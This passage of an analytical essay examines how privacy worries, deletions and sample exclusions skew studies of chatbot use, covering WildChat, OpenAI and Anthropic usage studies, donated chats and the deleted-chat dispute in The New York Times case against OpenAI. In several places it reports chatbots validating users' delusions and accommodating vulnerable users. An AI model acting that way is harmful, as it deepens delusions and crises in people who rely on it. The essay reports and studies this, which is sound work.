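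Scripts may also have influenced the Australian results. Ma and colleagues used conversations up to July 2025, including the months that Hicke and Tomlinson left out, and found that translation was the most common detailed category. Some of the apparent emphasis on getting tasks done could therefore come from scripts, unless most of the automated traffic came from other countries.

The public version of the newer release, WildChat-4.8M, is also missing toxic conversations. It has only 3.2 million conversations, despite its name. *RAW* explains that it excludes chats the moderation tool flagged, while a restricted version keeps them. The public version therefore lacks most of the toxicity WildChat is known for, and two studies of "WildChat" can reach different conclusions about sensitive use because they used different versions. Comparing the old release with the new public one could also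 make it seem that users had started to behave better.

Researchers also remove some conversations before analyzing a dataset. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied how often chatbots fail without the user complaining. The researchers started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and excluded those that the dataset's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, along with those in which the chatbot refused at once. They drew 100,000 of the remaining conversations at random and used Claude Opus 4.6 to label them. The labels marked a failure in 63% of the sample, and in 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong.

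Removing these chats makes sense for a study of ordinary tasks, since it is hard to define a successful answer to a jailbreak. But researchers can't use the remaining sample to study how chatbots fail people who make explicit or forbidden requests, and WildChat's anonymity seems to have attracted many such people. The sample may also be missing some people in distress, if their frank messages about self-harm or abuse were immediately refused or labeled "explicit".

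## How People Use ChatGPT and other measures of user welfare

A chatbot company can study how people use its product without recruiting anyone, by sampling chats that people wrote with no study in mind. This avoids the unusual mix of visitors that makes WildChat hard to interpret. But some common rules for excluding chats remove the conversations that privacy worries are most likely to affect. The problem is greatest in research on user welfare, because conversations about loneliness, delusions or suicidal thoughts are rare and people have strong reasons to hide them.

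### How OpenAI counted personal conversations

For OpenAI's September 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. OpenAI's Privacy Filter removed personal details, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, then labeled each message. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" makes no sense alone.

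The model assigned each message to exactly one of 24 categories. It put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role play. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that people rarely use ChatGPT for companionship or for social and emotional issues. But 1.9% of the roughly 2.6 billion messages people were sending each day by June 2025 is still about 50 million.

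The category is also narrower than the conclusion. If the accountant asks how to stop drinking before work, the model could reasonably classify his message as "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care" or "How-To Advice", and it would not count toward the 1.9% even if he were completely frank.

Sampling one message per conversation may lower the figure further. A conversation of 200 messages was as likely to be selected as a conversation of two, and Chatterji and colleagues describe weights that correct for daily traffic but not for length. The 1.9% is therefore closer to a share of conversations than to a share of messages. If personal conversations were three times as long as others, they would contain about 5.5% of all messages.

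Chatterji and colleagues checked the labels against human judgments of 149 WildChat conversations. If relationships came up as rarely in WildChat as in the ChatGPT sample, only about three of the 149 conversations would have been about them, too few to show how well the model recognizes the topic. The human raters agreed with each other only moderately about topics (a kappa of 0.46). WildChat's users were also anonymous, so a model that recognizes a frank confession there may miss a guarded one from someone logged in under their own name.

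The study's closest measure of welfare is an estimate of satisfaction, which used GPT-5 to classify signs of pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message. Self-expression, the group that includes relationships and role play, had more than seven good exchanges for every bad one, the best ratio of any topic. But human raters hardly agreed on which exchanges were good (a kappa of 0.13). The measure would also count users who thank the chatbot for terrible advice as satisfied, and it misses those who leave upset without sending another message.

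### Which exclusions could follow from being observed

The table lists the groups that Chatterji and colleagues excluded, whether awareness of being observed could put someone in each group, and how each exclusion probably affects the measured share of personal messages. The exclusion rules come from the study, but the last two columns are inferences.

| Left out of the sample | Could awareness of being observed be the reason? | Probable effect on the share of personal messages |
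|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out of model training | Yes, though some people object to AI training on principle | Lowers it, if these users write more about personal matters |
| Deleted conversations | Yes, though some people are only tidying up | Lowers it, if people delete personal chats more often |
| Deactivated accounts | Sometimes, if a user left over privacy | Unclear |
| Banned accounts | No, because OpenAI decides whom to ban | Unclear |
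| Users who gave their age as under 18 | No | Lowers it, if teenagers seek more emotional support |
| Logged-out users | Sometimes, if a user did not want a question tied to an account | Unclear |
| Business plans | No, because the exclusion depends on the type of plan | Raises it, because these users presumably write mostly about work |

Chatterji and colleagues left out logged-out users because their data had no messages from them before March 2025. But some people may log out to ask a question they don't want attached to their name, as the Korean interviewees did with separate free accounts. Employees may also avoid personal subjects on a business plan and raise them on their own accounts so their employer won't see them, which would add personal messages to the consumer sample.

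The absence of minors probably matters more than most of the other exclusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of chats from people who said chatbots had harmed them, cites American surveys in which 13% of teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and 52% regularly used AI for companionship. The age rule does not exclude teenagers who claim to be adults, and those with something to hide from a parent may be more likely to lie about their age.

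Chatterji and colleagues do not report how many conversations each rule removed from their sample, saying only that logged-out users were a minority. Outsiders could use those counts to calculate how far the true share might be from 1.9%, but without them it is hard to tell whether deletions removed 1% of conversations or 20%. The counts alone would not show whether deleted chats differ from the others, an issue that also arose in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

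The timing of deletions could distort trends too. If the researchers checked for deleted chats only once, at the end of the study, users had a year to delete a chat from July 2024 but only weeks to delete one from June 2025. If people delete personal chats more often than others, those chats would be scarcer in the older months, and personal use would seem to grow even if nobody's habits had changed. Messages that express a feeling or opinion without asking for anything rose from just under 8% of the total to 13.8% over that year. The timing of deletions could explain some of that increase, although most of it may well be real.

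### Temporary chats

A ChatGPT user who wants privacy for a single conversation can start a temporary chat, which stays out of the chat history. According to OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company does not use these chats to improve its models and may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Chatterji and colleagues don't mention temporary chats when they describe their sample.

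The study's rule about training excluded whole users, so it would not by itself remove a temporary chat from someone who allowed training on their other chats. However, the researchers labeled messages from as far back as May 2024 with a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. If OpenAI deleted temporary chats after 30 days throughout that period, most of them would have been gone before the model came out.

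Temporary chats were therefore probably missing from the sample, except any that users had saved as regular chats. This inference relies on current rules, which may differ from those of 2024, and OpenAI could have copied messages into a research table before erasing the originals. If temporary chats are missing, the sample lacks the conversations that users took the most direct step to keep off the record.

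### The ranking that put therapy first

Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 1.9% with a well-known ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders. *How People Are Really Using Gen AI* (2025) put therapy and companionship first among 100 uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders read online posts himself, tallied them by use, and ranked the uses by their perceived usefulness and scale of impact. Chatterji and colleagues think his results were unrepresentative because of his sources, which included Reddit, Quora and online articles.

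The two results conflict less than they seem to. In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* (2025), Zao-Sanders replied that therapy and companionship made up only about 4% of his data. That can be enough to rank first in a list of more than a hundred entries. About 20% of his uses concerned learning and education, but he spread them over many entries, whereas OpenAI put all tutoring and teaching into one category, with 10.2% of messages. If he had used OpenAI's categories, therapy would probably not have come first.

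The remaining gap, between 4% and 1.9%, could come from the Reddit posts or from OpenAI's sample. People tend to post about experiences that moved or surprised them, and rarely about routine tasks such as having a chatbot shorten an email. If 1.9% is the true share and people are twice as likely to post about emotional support as about anything else, then by the formula for measured prevalence, emotional support would make up about 3.7% of posts. The same gap would appear if 3.7% were the true share and personal conversations were half as likely as others to reach OpenAI's sample, which would then show about 1.9%.

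Zao-Sanders argues that aliases let people discuss therapy and other intimate uses that do not show up in companies' sanitized data. This is plausible for Reddit but less so for LinkedIn, where most people post under their own names and want to look good at their jobs. Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the next edition of the ranking drew nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, and again put therapy first. People on TikTok and YouTube also want viewers, and a story about a chatbot saving a marriage will attract more of them than a story about a chatbot helping with a spreadsheet.

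Surveys seem to show far more emotional use than either source. Moore and colleagues cite national surveys in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for social companionship, and an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. These figures are shares of people, whereas the 1.9% is a share of messages, and a small share of messages can still come from many people who turn to chatbots when they are upset. For example, if 24% of users sought help with their mental health in 8% of their conversations, and the rest never did, the overall share would be 1.9%.

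### OpenAI's rates of distress

In October 2025, a month after the usage study, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many users showed signs of a crisis. It gives a rate for users and a rate for messages in three areas.

| Signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
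| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, because one person can show several of these signs. The suicide rate for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the rate for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Zao-Sanders put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million that December, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

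These people were ordinary ChatGPT users who had not joined a study. Some may have known that OpenAI looks for signs of danger, since the company had said in August that it sent some conversations for human review when a user seemed likely to cause physical harm. A person who feared that a stranger would read the chat, or that someone would call the police, could leave out a suicidal thought or only hint at it. Moore and colleagues point out that people have many euphemisms for suicide, and a classifier may not recognize them. Omitting or hinting at suicidal thoughts would lower the measured rates.

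False alarms have the opposite effect. OpenAI compares its system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. The company accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but it does not say how many flagged messages were false alarms or whether it corrected the rates for them.

False alarms can also hide an observer effect. Suppose that 500 messages in a million express suicidal thoughts, and that a classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag 400 real cases and about 500 false ones, a measured rate of 0.09%. If a news story about monitoring then stopped half of the suicidal messages, the classifier would flag 200 real cases and the same 500 false ones, and the measured rate would fall only to 0.07%. A modest dip in the measured rate could therefore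 mean that half the people in crisis had stopped mentioning it. These numbers are invented, but any classifier for rare events has this weakness.

OpenAI does not say whether its distress rates include deleted chats, temporary chats or chats from people who opted out of training. Its safety systems may cover more chats than the usage study did, because OpenAI can keep temporary chats for safety purposes. If so, the distress rates avoid some of the usage study's gaps, but they are not shares of the same set of conversations. OpenAI also warns that it may change its definitions and methods, so later rates might not be comparable with earlier ones.

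### Anthropic's studies of emotional use and user control

Anthropic also found that emotional use makes up a small share of conversations. Tom's Guide's *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship* reports that the company analyzed 4.5 million conversations with Claude. Moore and colleagues report that 2.9% were "affective", such as those in which people sought emotional support, advice or companionship. This is higher than OpenAI's 1.9%, but Anthropic defined the category differently and has different users, so the gap is weak evidence of which company's users are franker.

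Anthropic's classifiers agreed with human raters on 84.3% of labels for the type of affective conversation and 89.8% for whether there was pushback. Another classifier rated how positive or negative people's messages were, and Anthropic tested it partly on film reviews, where it was right 92.4% of the time. Film reviewers want readers to know what they think, but someone who suspects that a chat is not private may write "I'm fine" when they aren't, and neither a human rater nor a classifier would have reason to doubt it.

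In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude's logs without reading them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each of roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the categories of answers and their percentages (Anthropic, 2026). This was done with a renamed version of Clio, a tool Anthropic had used to find coordinated misuse.

Two of the projects concern welfare. A Stanford lab studied how much control people keep when they work with Claude, which bears on worries that chatbots erode people's autonomy. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its answers instead of copying them. But in more than half of the conversations, people handed over tasks with serious consequences, often legal or financial. In early results from an Oxford group, people seemed more positive when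 Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed.

Users had not joined either project, so they could not have written with its questions in mind, but they could still have left out whatever they did not want Anthropic to know. The larger gap in the Stanford result may be what people do after the chat. A log can show that someone asked Claude to rewrite a paragraph, but not whether they followed its advice about a divorce without asking anyone else. A person ashamed of relying on a chatbot might also pretend to have already made the decision, which would make users look more independent than they are.

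Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier's errors are hard to catch when privacy protections prevent anyone from reading the conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories in Claude's logs, because WildChat has more casual and creative use. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review.

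### What a randomized trial can fix

A log shows that distressed people use a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot made them better or worse. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to address this by pairing a randomized trial with an analysis of ChatGPT's logs. Their paper, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, presents the project as an attempt to learn how talking to chatbots affects people's social and emotional well-being.

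The log analysis and the randomized trial have different weaknesses. People whose ordinary chats appear in the logs don't know about the study, so they have no reason to please the researchers. But those who use a chatbot most may have been lonelier to begin with, and researchers can't use the logs to separate this from any effect of the chatbot. Random assignment solves that problem by making the groups similar on average at the start, but the participants know that researchers are studying them. They may avoid embarrassing subjects in their chats and understate their troubles when researchers ask.

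Observation biases a trial's comparison when the groups react to it differently. If being watched leads everyone to report one point less loneliness on a ten-point scale, both groups' averages fall by one point and the difference between them stays the same. But suppose one group has to discuss personal matters with the chatbot and the other discusses everyday facts. The first group may feel more exposed and understate their loneliness by two points, while the others understate it by one. The personal conversations would then appear to reduce loneliness by a point even if they had no effect. If participants instead expect the researchers to find harm and try to help them find it, the error could make chatbots look worse.

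Researchers who have both a trial and logs could look for reactions to being observed by comparing participants' chats with those of similar users outside the trial. If sensitive topics made up a smaller share of participants' chats, that would suggest they were holding back, though people who volunteer for a month of questions may also differ from those who don't.

### Donated chats

When users donate their conversations, outside researchers get them in full and can often ask the donors about them. In most such projects, people choose what to share only after writing it, as ShareChat's users did.

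Payment affects who agrees to share their logs. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used conversations about finance and health obtained through Measure Protocol, a company that collects data on people's behavior. Participants chose whether to contribute their ChatGPT or Gemini histories and were paid if they did. Someone who has asked about bankruptcy or a sexually transmitted disease may be less willing to accept that offer than someone with nothing embarrassing in their history. Payment probably reduces another bias, because it brings in people with no particular complaint or enthusiasm to share.

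*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audits how companion chatbots answer vulnerable users, using 553 transcripts that people donated from Character.AI and Replika. The researchers warn that donors chose what to share. The researchers then dropped transcripts that were too short or that contained role play unconnected with the user's real identity. They kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI, leaving 145 in total.

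Filtering out role play made sense for a study of vulnerable people, since a user playing a dragon is not confiding in anyone. But people also use role play to talk about themselves indirectly, as the accountant did with the "friend". A teenager who invents a character with a violent father may be describing her own father. If the researchers took her story for fiction, they would exclude a vulnerable user, and the users in the donated sample would look less troubled than they were.

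The same study also used 386 transcripts from an experiment in which 110 people talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks. These participants knew about the research before they typed, so they could censor themselves as well as refuse to take part. The researchers attribute differences between the two sources to the datasets as a whole, because the people, chatbots and collection methods all differed. Nobody can therefore use the comparison to measure how much the experiment's participants held back.

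Combining datasets does not remove a bias they share. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing collections. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The Observatory is independent of the companies, and with about 5,000 users and 52 models, it is more varied than a single company's logs. But all of its users agreed to share their chats with researchers. If people with sensitive chats refuse more often, adding another such collection would make estimates of how people use AI more precise but no more accurate.

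### People who say a chatbot harmed them

People who want others to recognize that they were harmed may hand over thousands of messages that most donors would delete. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 such people. They recruited participants through a private social media site, public announcements, word of mouth, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. In some cases, family members provided the logs.

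The chats are more candid than survey answers would be. Every participant expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or friendship toward it, and the researchers confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence toward others. Three participants felt they were being watched. One of them still wrote about killing OpenAI employees, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Feeling watched evidently does not stop everyone from writing candidly, especially people in crisis.

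The donors could still choose what to hand over. All the survey questions were optional, and Moore and colleagues note that the logs often leave out part of a person's history with chatbots. Someone who blames a chatbot for a breakdown might omit earlier chats that show the delusion had already started, or ones in which the chatbot urged them to see a doctor. By the end of 2025, people had filed lawsuits against OpenAI over delusions and suicides, which could give a donor with a similar complaint a financial reason to be selective. Selective donation would probably favor conversations that make the chatbot look responsible, though nothing suggests that any of the 19 donors did this, and journalists had independently confirmed some of their stories.

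The researchers' selection skews the sample in the same direction. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, along with eight that were not in English and others that were hard to process. This suited their aim of describing delusional conversations rather than counting them, but it means that every remaining log contains delusions by design. The logs excluded for showing no delusions might have been useful for another purpose, since they came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Some of those people may have suffered another kind of harm, and some may have left out their worst conversations.

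*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 185 written reports and no chats. People submitted the reports to the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Both studies drew on the same support group, and some people may appear in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be.

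The written reports describe what happened after the conversations, which chat logs usually don't show. A third described the breakdown of a relationship, 17% described the loss of a job, and four reports described a death by suicide. The reports are less reliable about the conversations themselves. In 49% of the reports involving delusions, the writer said that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true share could be much higher, since people wrote from memory and the form for relatives and friends did not ask about the chatbot's replies. It could also be lower if people looking for an explanation exaggerated the chatbot's role.

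Comparing people's accounts of themselves with those from relatives and friends shows some of what each group leaves out. Relatives and friends mentioned loss of insight (no longer recognizing one's beliefs as a symptom) more often than the affected people did, by 37.9 percentage points. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who have lost insight may be unable to report it, and that relatives may write in about more severe or more visible cases. However, 54.7% of the people describing themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, while only 8.9% of the reports from others did. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses, which probably explains the low figure more than any wish to hide them.

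These studies can't show how common such harm is. People who recovered quietly had no reason to contact a support group, so the typical case looks more severe than it is. Some of the most severe cases are also missing, because people who still believe that their chatbot is conscious would not describe themselves as harmed. Doctors' records don't depend on volunteers. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. But a case gets into those notes only if the patient or someone else mentions the chatbot, and a patient afraid of losing access to it may not.

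## Deleted chats in the New York Times case against OpenAI

Chatterji and colleagues left deleted conversations out of their study of ChatGPT, and outsiders can't tell how much this changed the results. Lawyers have argued over a similar problem in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces text from their articles for users. There are too many conversations to examine, so both sides rely on samples. A sample of surviving conversations will understate how often this happens if users are more likely to delete the conversations that contain article text.

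The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organizations later joined the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers object to OpenAI's use of their articles to train its models and also claim that ChatGPT reproduces articles in its answers. Conversation logs are the main evidence for the second claim.

### How OpenAI deletes chats

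ChatGPT normally stores conversations so that users can return to them. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said users can avoid this by deleting a chat, deleting their account, or starting a temporary chat. OpenAI then erases the data within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. Until then, it can still compare deleted chats with the ones users kept.

Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can't delete individual logs. OpenAI deletes all the API logs it stores after 30 days. This removes sensitive and ordinary requests alike, so it doesn't change the share of either within a given month, whereas deletion by users can.

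### The argument about covering tracks

The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls "were also more likely to ask OpenAI to delete their output data". If so, the chats that OpenAI still had would understate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. At a hearing in January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, imagined a user who had found a way around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything.

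Both are concealment, but they would affect the logs at different times. Someone who always hides their chats deletes each one soon after writing it, but someone reacting to the lawsuit may delete chats that are a year old. News in 2025 could therefore change what a researcher finds in the logs for 2024.

OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence for any of this. It said they had not shown that ordinary users got articles out of ChatGPT, and that the Times had admitted its own examples did not reflect average use. OpenAI said the publishers' experts had resorted to absurd prompts to produce such examples, including a threat to murder a kitten. It argued that the publishers also had not shown that deleted chats contained more of their articles than other chats did. OpenAI added that it still had tens of billions of conversations, more than enough for a representative sample.

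The size of the collection does not resolve the publishers' objection. Suppose that one chat in 10,000 reproduces an article, and that users delete half of those chats but only a tenth of all others. A random sample of 20 million retained chats would contain about 1,110 that reproduce an article, give or take 65, whereas an unbiased sample would contain about 2,000. A sample of 120 million would contain about 6,670, give or take 160, instead of 12,000. Both counts are 44% too low, and the larger sample only reduces the random error relative to the count, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

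OpenAI's objection about evidence is stronger. People who get an article from ChatGPT may want to keep it, and many probably don't think they have done anything wrong. They might delete fewer chats than people who ask about a rash or a divorce, in which case the retained logs would overstate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. If it hardly ever does, selective deletion could hide only a small number of cases.

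However, the publishers could hardly have produced the evidence themselves, because it was in chats that only OpenAI held and was deleting within a month. Preserving those chats long enough to test the theory was reasonable, even though nobody had shown it to be true.

### The preservation order

Wang initially denied the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" in January 2025, though she asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted.

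Wang changed her position after the publishers raised the issue again in May. In her *Order* of May 13, 2025, she directed OpenAI to preserve and set aside all log data that it would otherwise delete, including data that users or privacy laws required it to erase. She wrote that OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep such data without an order, and that a new letter from the publishers suggested that a significant number of conversations had been deleted. OpenAI complained that the publishers' letter falsely accused it of destroying data in response to events in the lawsuit, and that Wang had issued the order before it could reply.

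A small number of deleted chats can't much change the overall share of chats that reproduce an article unless the deleted ones are very unusual. OpenAI said that it had kept tens of billions of conversations, and the publishers later alleged that it had erased billions of others that users had deleted or chosen not to save. Taken literally, these descriptions put the erased share between about 2% and a third. If erased chats were five times as likely as retained ones to reproduce an article, the true rate would be 8% above the retained rate if 2% of chats were erased, and more than double it if a third were.

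OpenAI asked Wang on May 15 to reconsider, and she refused the next day. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld her order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Stein thus accepted selective deletion as a reasonable suspicion, not as an established fact.

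OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. Under the parties' *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations* (2025), OpenAI kept what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named, many of them news sites. Those chats may help the publishers investigate particular sites, but they can't show how common any behavior is among ordinary users.

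### Comparing deleted chats with the rest

In her *Order* of May 16, 2025, Wang refused to reconsider and pointed out that OpenAI's position assumed deleted and retained chats were alike. She invited the parties to propose a way to find out whether the chats marked for deletion "differ in any material way from the retained logs".

OpenAI suggested comparing a sample of all chats, including deleted and temporary ones, with a sample that left those out, and Wang endorsed the idea at a hearing on May 27. OpenAI set out the details in a *Proposed Order* submitted to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York on June 6, 2025. Each sample would contain five million randomly drawn rows, where a row holds a user's prompt and ChatGPT's answer. Both would come from American users of the Free, Plus and Pro versions between April 14 and May 14, 2025. OpenAI would then search the prompts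 for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", and give the publishers' outside lawyers the number of matches in each sample.

Almost all of these chats predate the order, so news of it could not have affected what people typed in them. Because of the 30-day delay, recently deleted chats still existed when the order came.

However, the design compares retained chats with all chats instead of with deleted ones. Most of the "all" sample would also be retained chats, which dilutes any difference. OpenAI argued that the publishers had implicitly admitted that at most 0.006% of the data could bear on their claims. At that rate, the retained sample would contain about 300 matches. If 5% of all rows were deleted or temporary, and matches were twice as common among them, the other sample would contain about 315. Chance could easily produce a gap of 40, so the comparison would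 miss a real twofold difference. A sample of five million deleted or temporary rows would contain about 600 matches, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Keywords might match far more often than that, because people mention The New York Times for many reasons. The samples could then reveal smaller differences, but these would mostly be differences in how often people delete ordinary questions about the news. A search of prompts would also miss anyone who pasted in the opening of an article and asked for the rest without naming the newspaper. To catch such cases, OpenAI would have had to search ChatGPT's answers for passages from the articles.

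MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reports that Wang signed an agreed version of the sampling plan in August, and that the parties were then to discuss its effect on the preservation order in private. The signed plan may differ from the June proposal. In their later motion for sanctions, the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), say that OpenAI carried out a comparison. But the findings are blacked out in the public copy of the motion, and no result appears to have been published elsewhere.

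The publishers agreed to end the preservation duty a few weeks later, but this does not reliably show whether the samples differed. OpenAI's June proposal would have canceled the order if the publishers claimed no difference between the samples, so they may have agreed because they found none. Or they may have settled for the five months of data OpenAI had already set aside.

### The 20 million conversations

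The publishers also needed a sample of retained chats to measure how ChatGPT used their work. They asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. The publishers accepted but kept the right to ask for more. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works.

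Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026. He agreed that chats unrelated to the publishers could still be relevant, for instance to OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair. The full sample is also better for measurement, because it provides the total needed to calculate any rate and lets the publishers check for cases that a keyword search would miss. Stein found that users were protected enough by limiting the sample to 20 million chats, removing personal details and an existing court order that restricted use of the evidence.

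This did not settle the argument about deletion, because OpenAI drew the 20 million chats from those it had retained. The publishers allege that more than a million of the chats in the sample, about 5%, were deleted after selection but before OpenAI handed the sample over, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total replaced at 10%, although 731,402 is less than 4% of 20 million, which would make the total about 9%.

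If users requested the deletions, the first group would be a rare public clue to how many old chats people delete within a few months. The publishers blame OpenAI's "ongoing deletions" and don't say in the public text how many of the deletions users had requested. They also say that deletion continued in violation of the preservation order. OpenAI told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving prompts and answers "on a going-forward basis". Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI saved new chats but let older ones disappear.

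Replacing the deleted chats with random retained ones would restore the sample's full size but not its mix of topics. If the deleted chats were unusual, the sample would become less representative, as the publishers had feared. The publishers also contend that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web, but the public copy omits their expert's figures.

Redaction caused a separate problem. OpenAI's software made 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, in the version it delivered in December 2025, which Wang called unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The publishers say that even this one hides some of their names and web domains. If so, a search for them would find too few matches even if nothing had been deleted.

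In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say that OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023, six months before the Times sued. The lawsuit could not have led anyone to delete those chats before OpenAI copied them, so they avoid the problem in Wang's example. People could still have deleted chats for other reasons, and OpenAI has said that these collections are not representative. The collections also lack chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web.

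### The request for sanctions

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding its ability to search its logs and deleting evidence. They want OpenAI barred from relying on the 20 million conversations. They also want the court to find that the logs show, or would have shown, ChatGPT reproducing and drawing on their articles on a large scale, and to tell the jury so. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its formal answer in August, it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

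No ruling on the request appears to have been published. Rijo (2026) reported on November 2, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the parties were also still waiting for a decision on whether the main claims need a trial.

A ruling for the publishers would not show what the deleted chats contained. American courts may presume that lost evidence was unfavorable to a party that destroyed it on purpose, partly so that nobody gains by destroying it. Researchers have no such rule, and they can learn little about how often a subject came up in deleted chats from a company's reasons for erasing them.

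### Whether users changed their behavior

The preservation order created a possible natural experiment, in which researchers compare people's behavior before and after an outside event changes their circumstances. For several months in 2025, deleting a chat removed it from the user's account but not from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief operating officer announced this on June 5 in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (Lightcap, 2025).

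Users' reactions would have depended on why they had been deleting chats. Someone who wanted to hide a conversation from a partner had no reason to stop, because the chat still vanished from the account. Someone worried about OpenAI or the courts might have stopped deleting and begun leaving things out of their chats, or moved to another service. The accountant who deletes his questions about drinking so that his wife won't see them would have kept deleting them, unless he also feared that they could come up in a custody dispute.

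Nobody appears to have published a measurement of any such change in deletions, temporary chats or topics. In November 2025 OpenAI gave the publishers figures on temporary and deleted chats, including a separate set for April through July, but the public copy of the sanctions motion omits them. Even the full figures might not show whether there was a change, because a single total for those four months would combine the weeks before the order with the weeks after it.

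Weekly counts would be more useful. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities, so their users could serve as a comparison group. However, they use ChatGPT for different purposes, and their administrators control how long chats are kept. OpenAI's duty to keep deleted chats ended in September, which allows another check. If people deleted fewer chats in June and more again once they learned that deletion worked, the order would be a more likely cause than a summer lull or a new model. The news in August that Google was listing shared chats would complicate the comparison.

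Most of the public evidence is of alarm about the order. OpenAI gave the court ten exhibits showing public concern about it, and someone tried to join the case to protest against intrusion into the affairs of people with no stake in it, but the court denied that request on procedural grounds. These reactions show that some people objected, but not that they changed what they typed. Many other users may never have heard of the order.

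OpenAI also told the court that users feel freer to use ChatGPT when they control which conversations it keeps, and that the promise of deletion is essential to their openness. It supported this with an employee's declaration, and it had an interest in persuading the judges that the order would do harm. The claim also seems to conflict with OpenAI's position that nobody had reason to think deleted chats were different from retained ones. Both can be true if people delete their most private conversations but not the ones that contain news articles. The retained logs could then be adequate for the copyright case but misleading for a study of loneliness, and a search for newspaper names would not reveal the difference.

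The preserved chats could help answer that question, but researchers can't use them. Lightcap wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them, and only to meet legal obligations. Wang had also said she was not interested in having OpenAI give them to the publishers.

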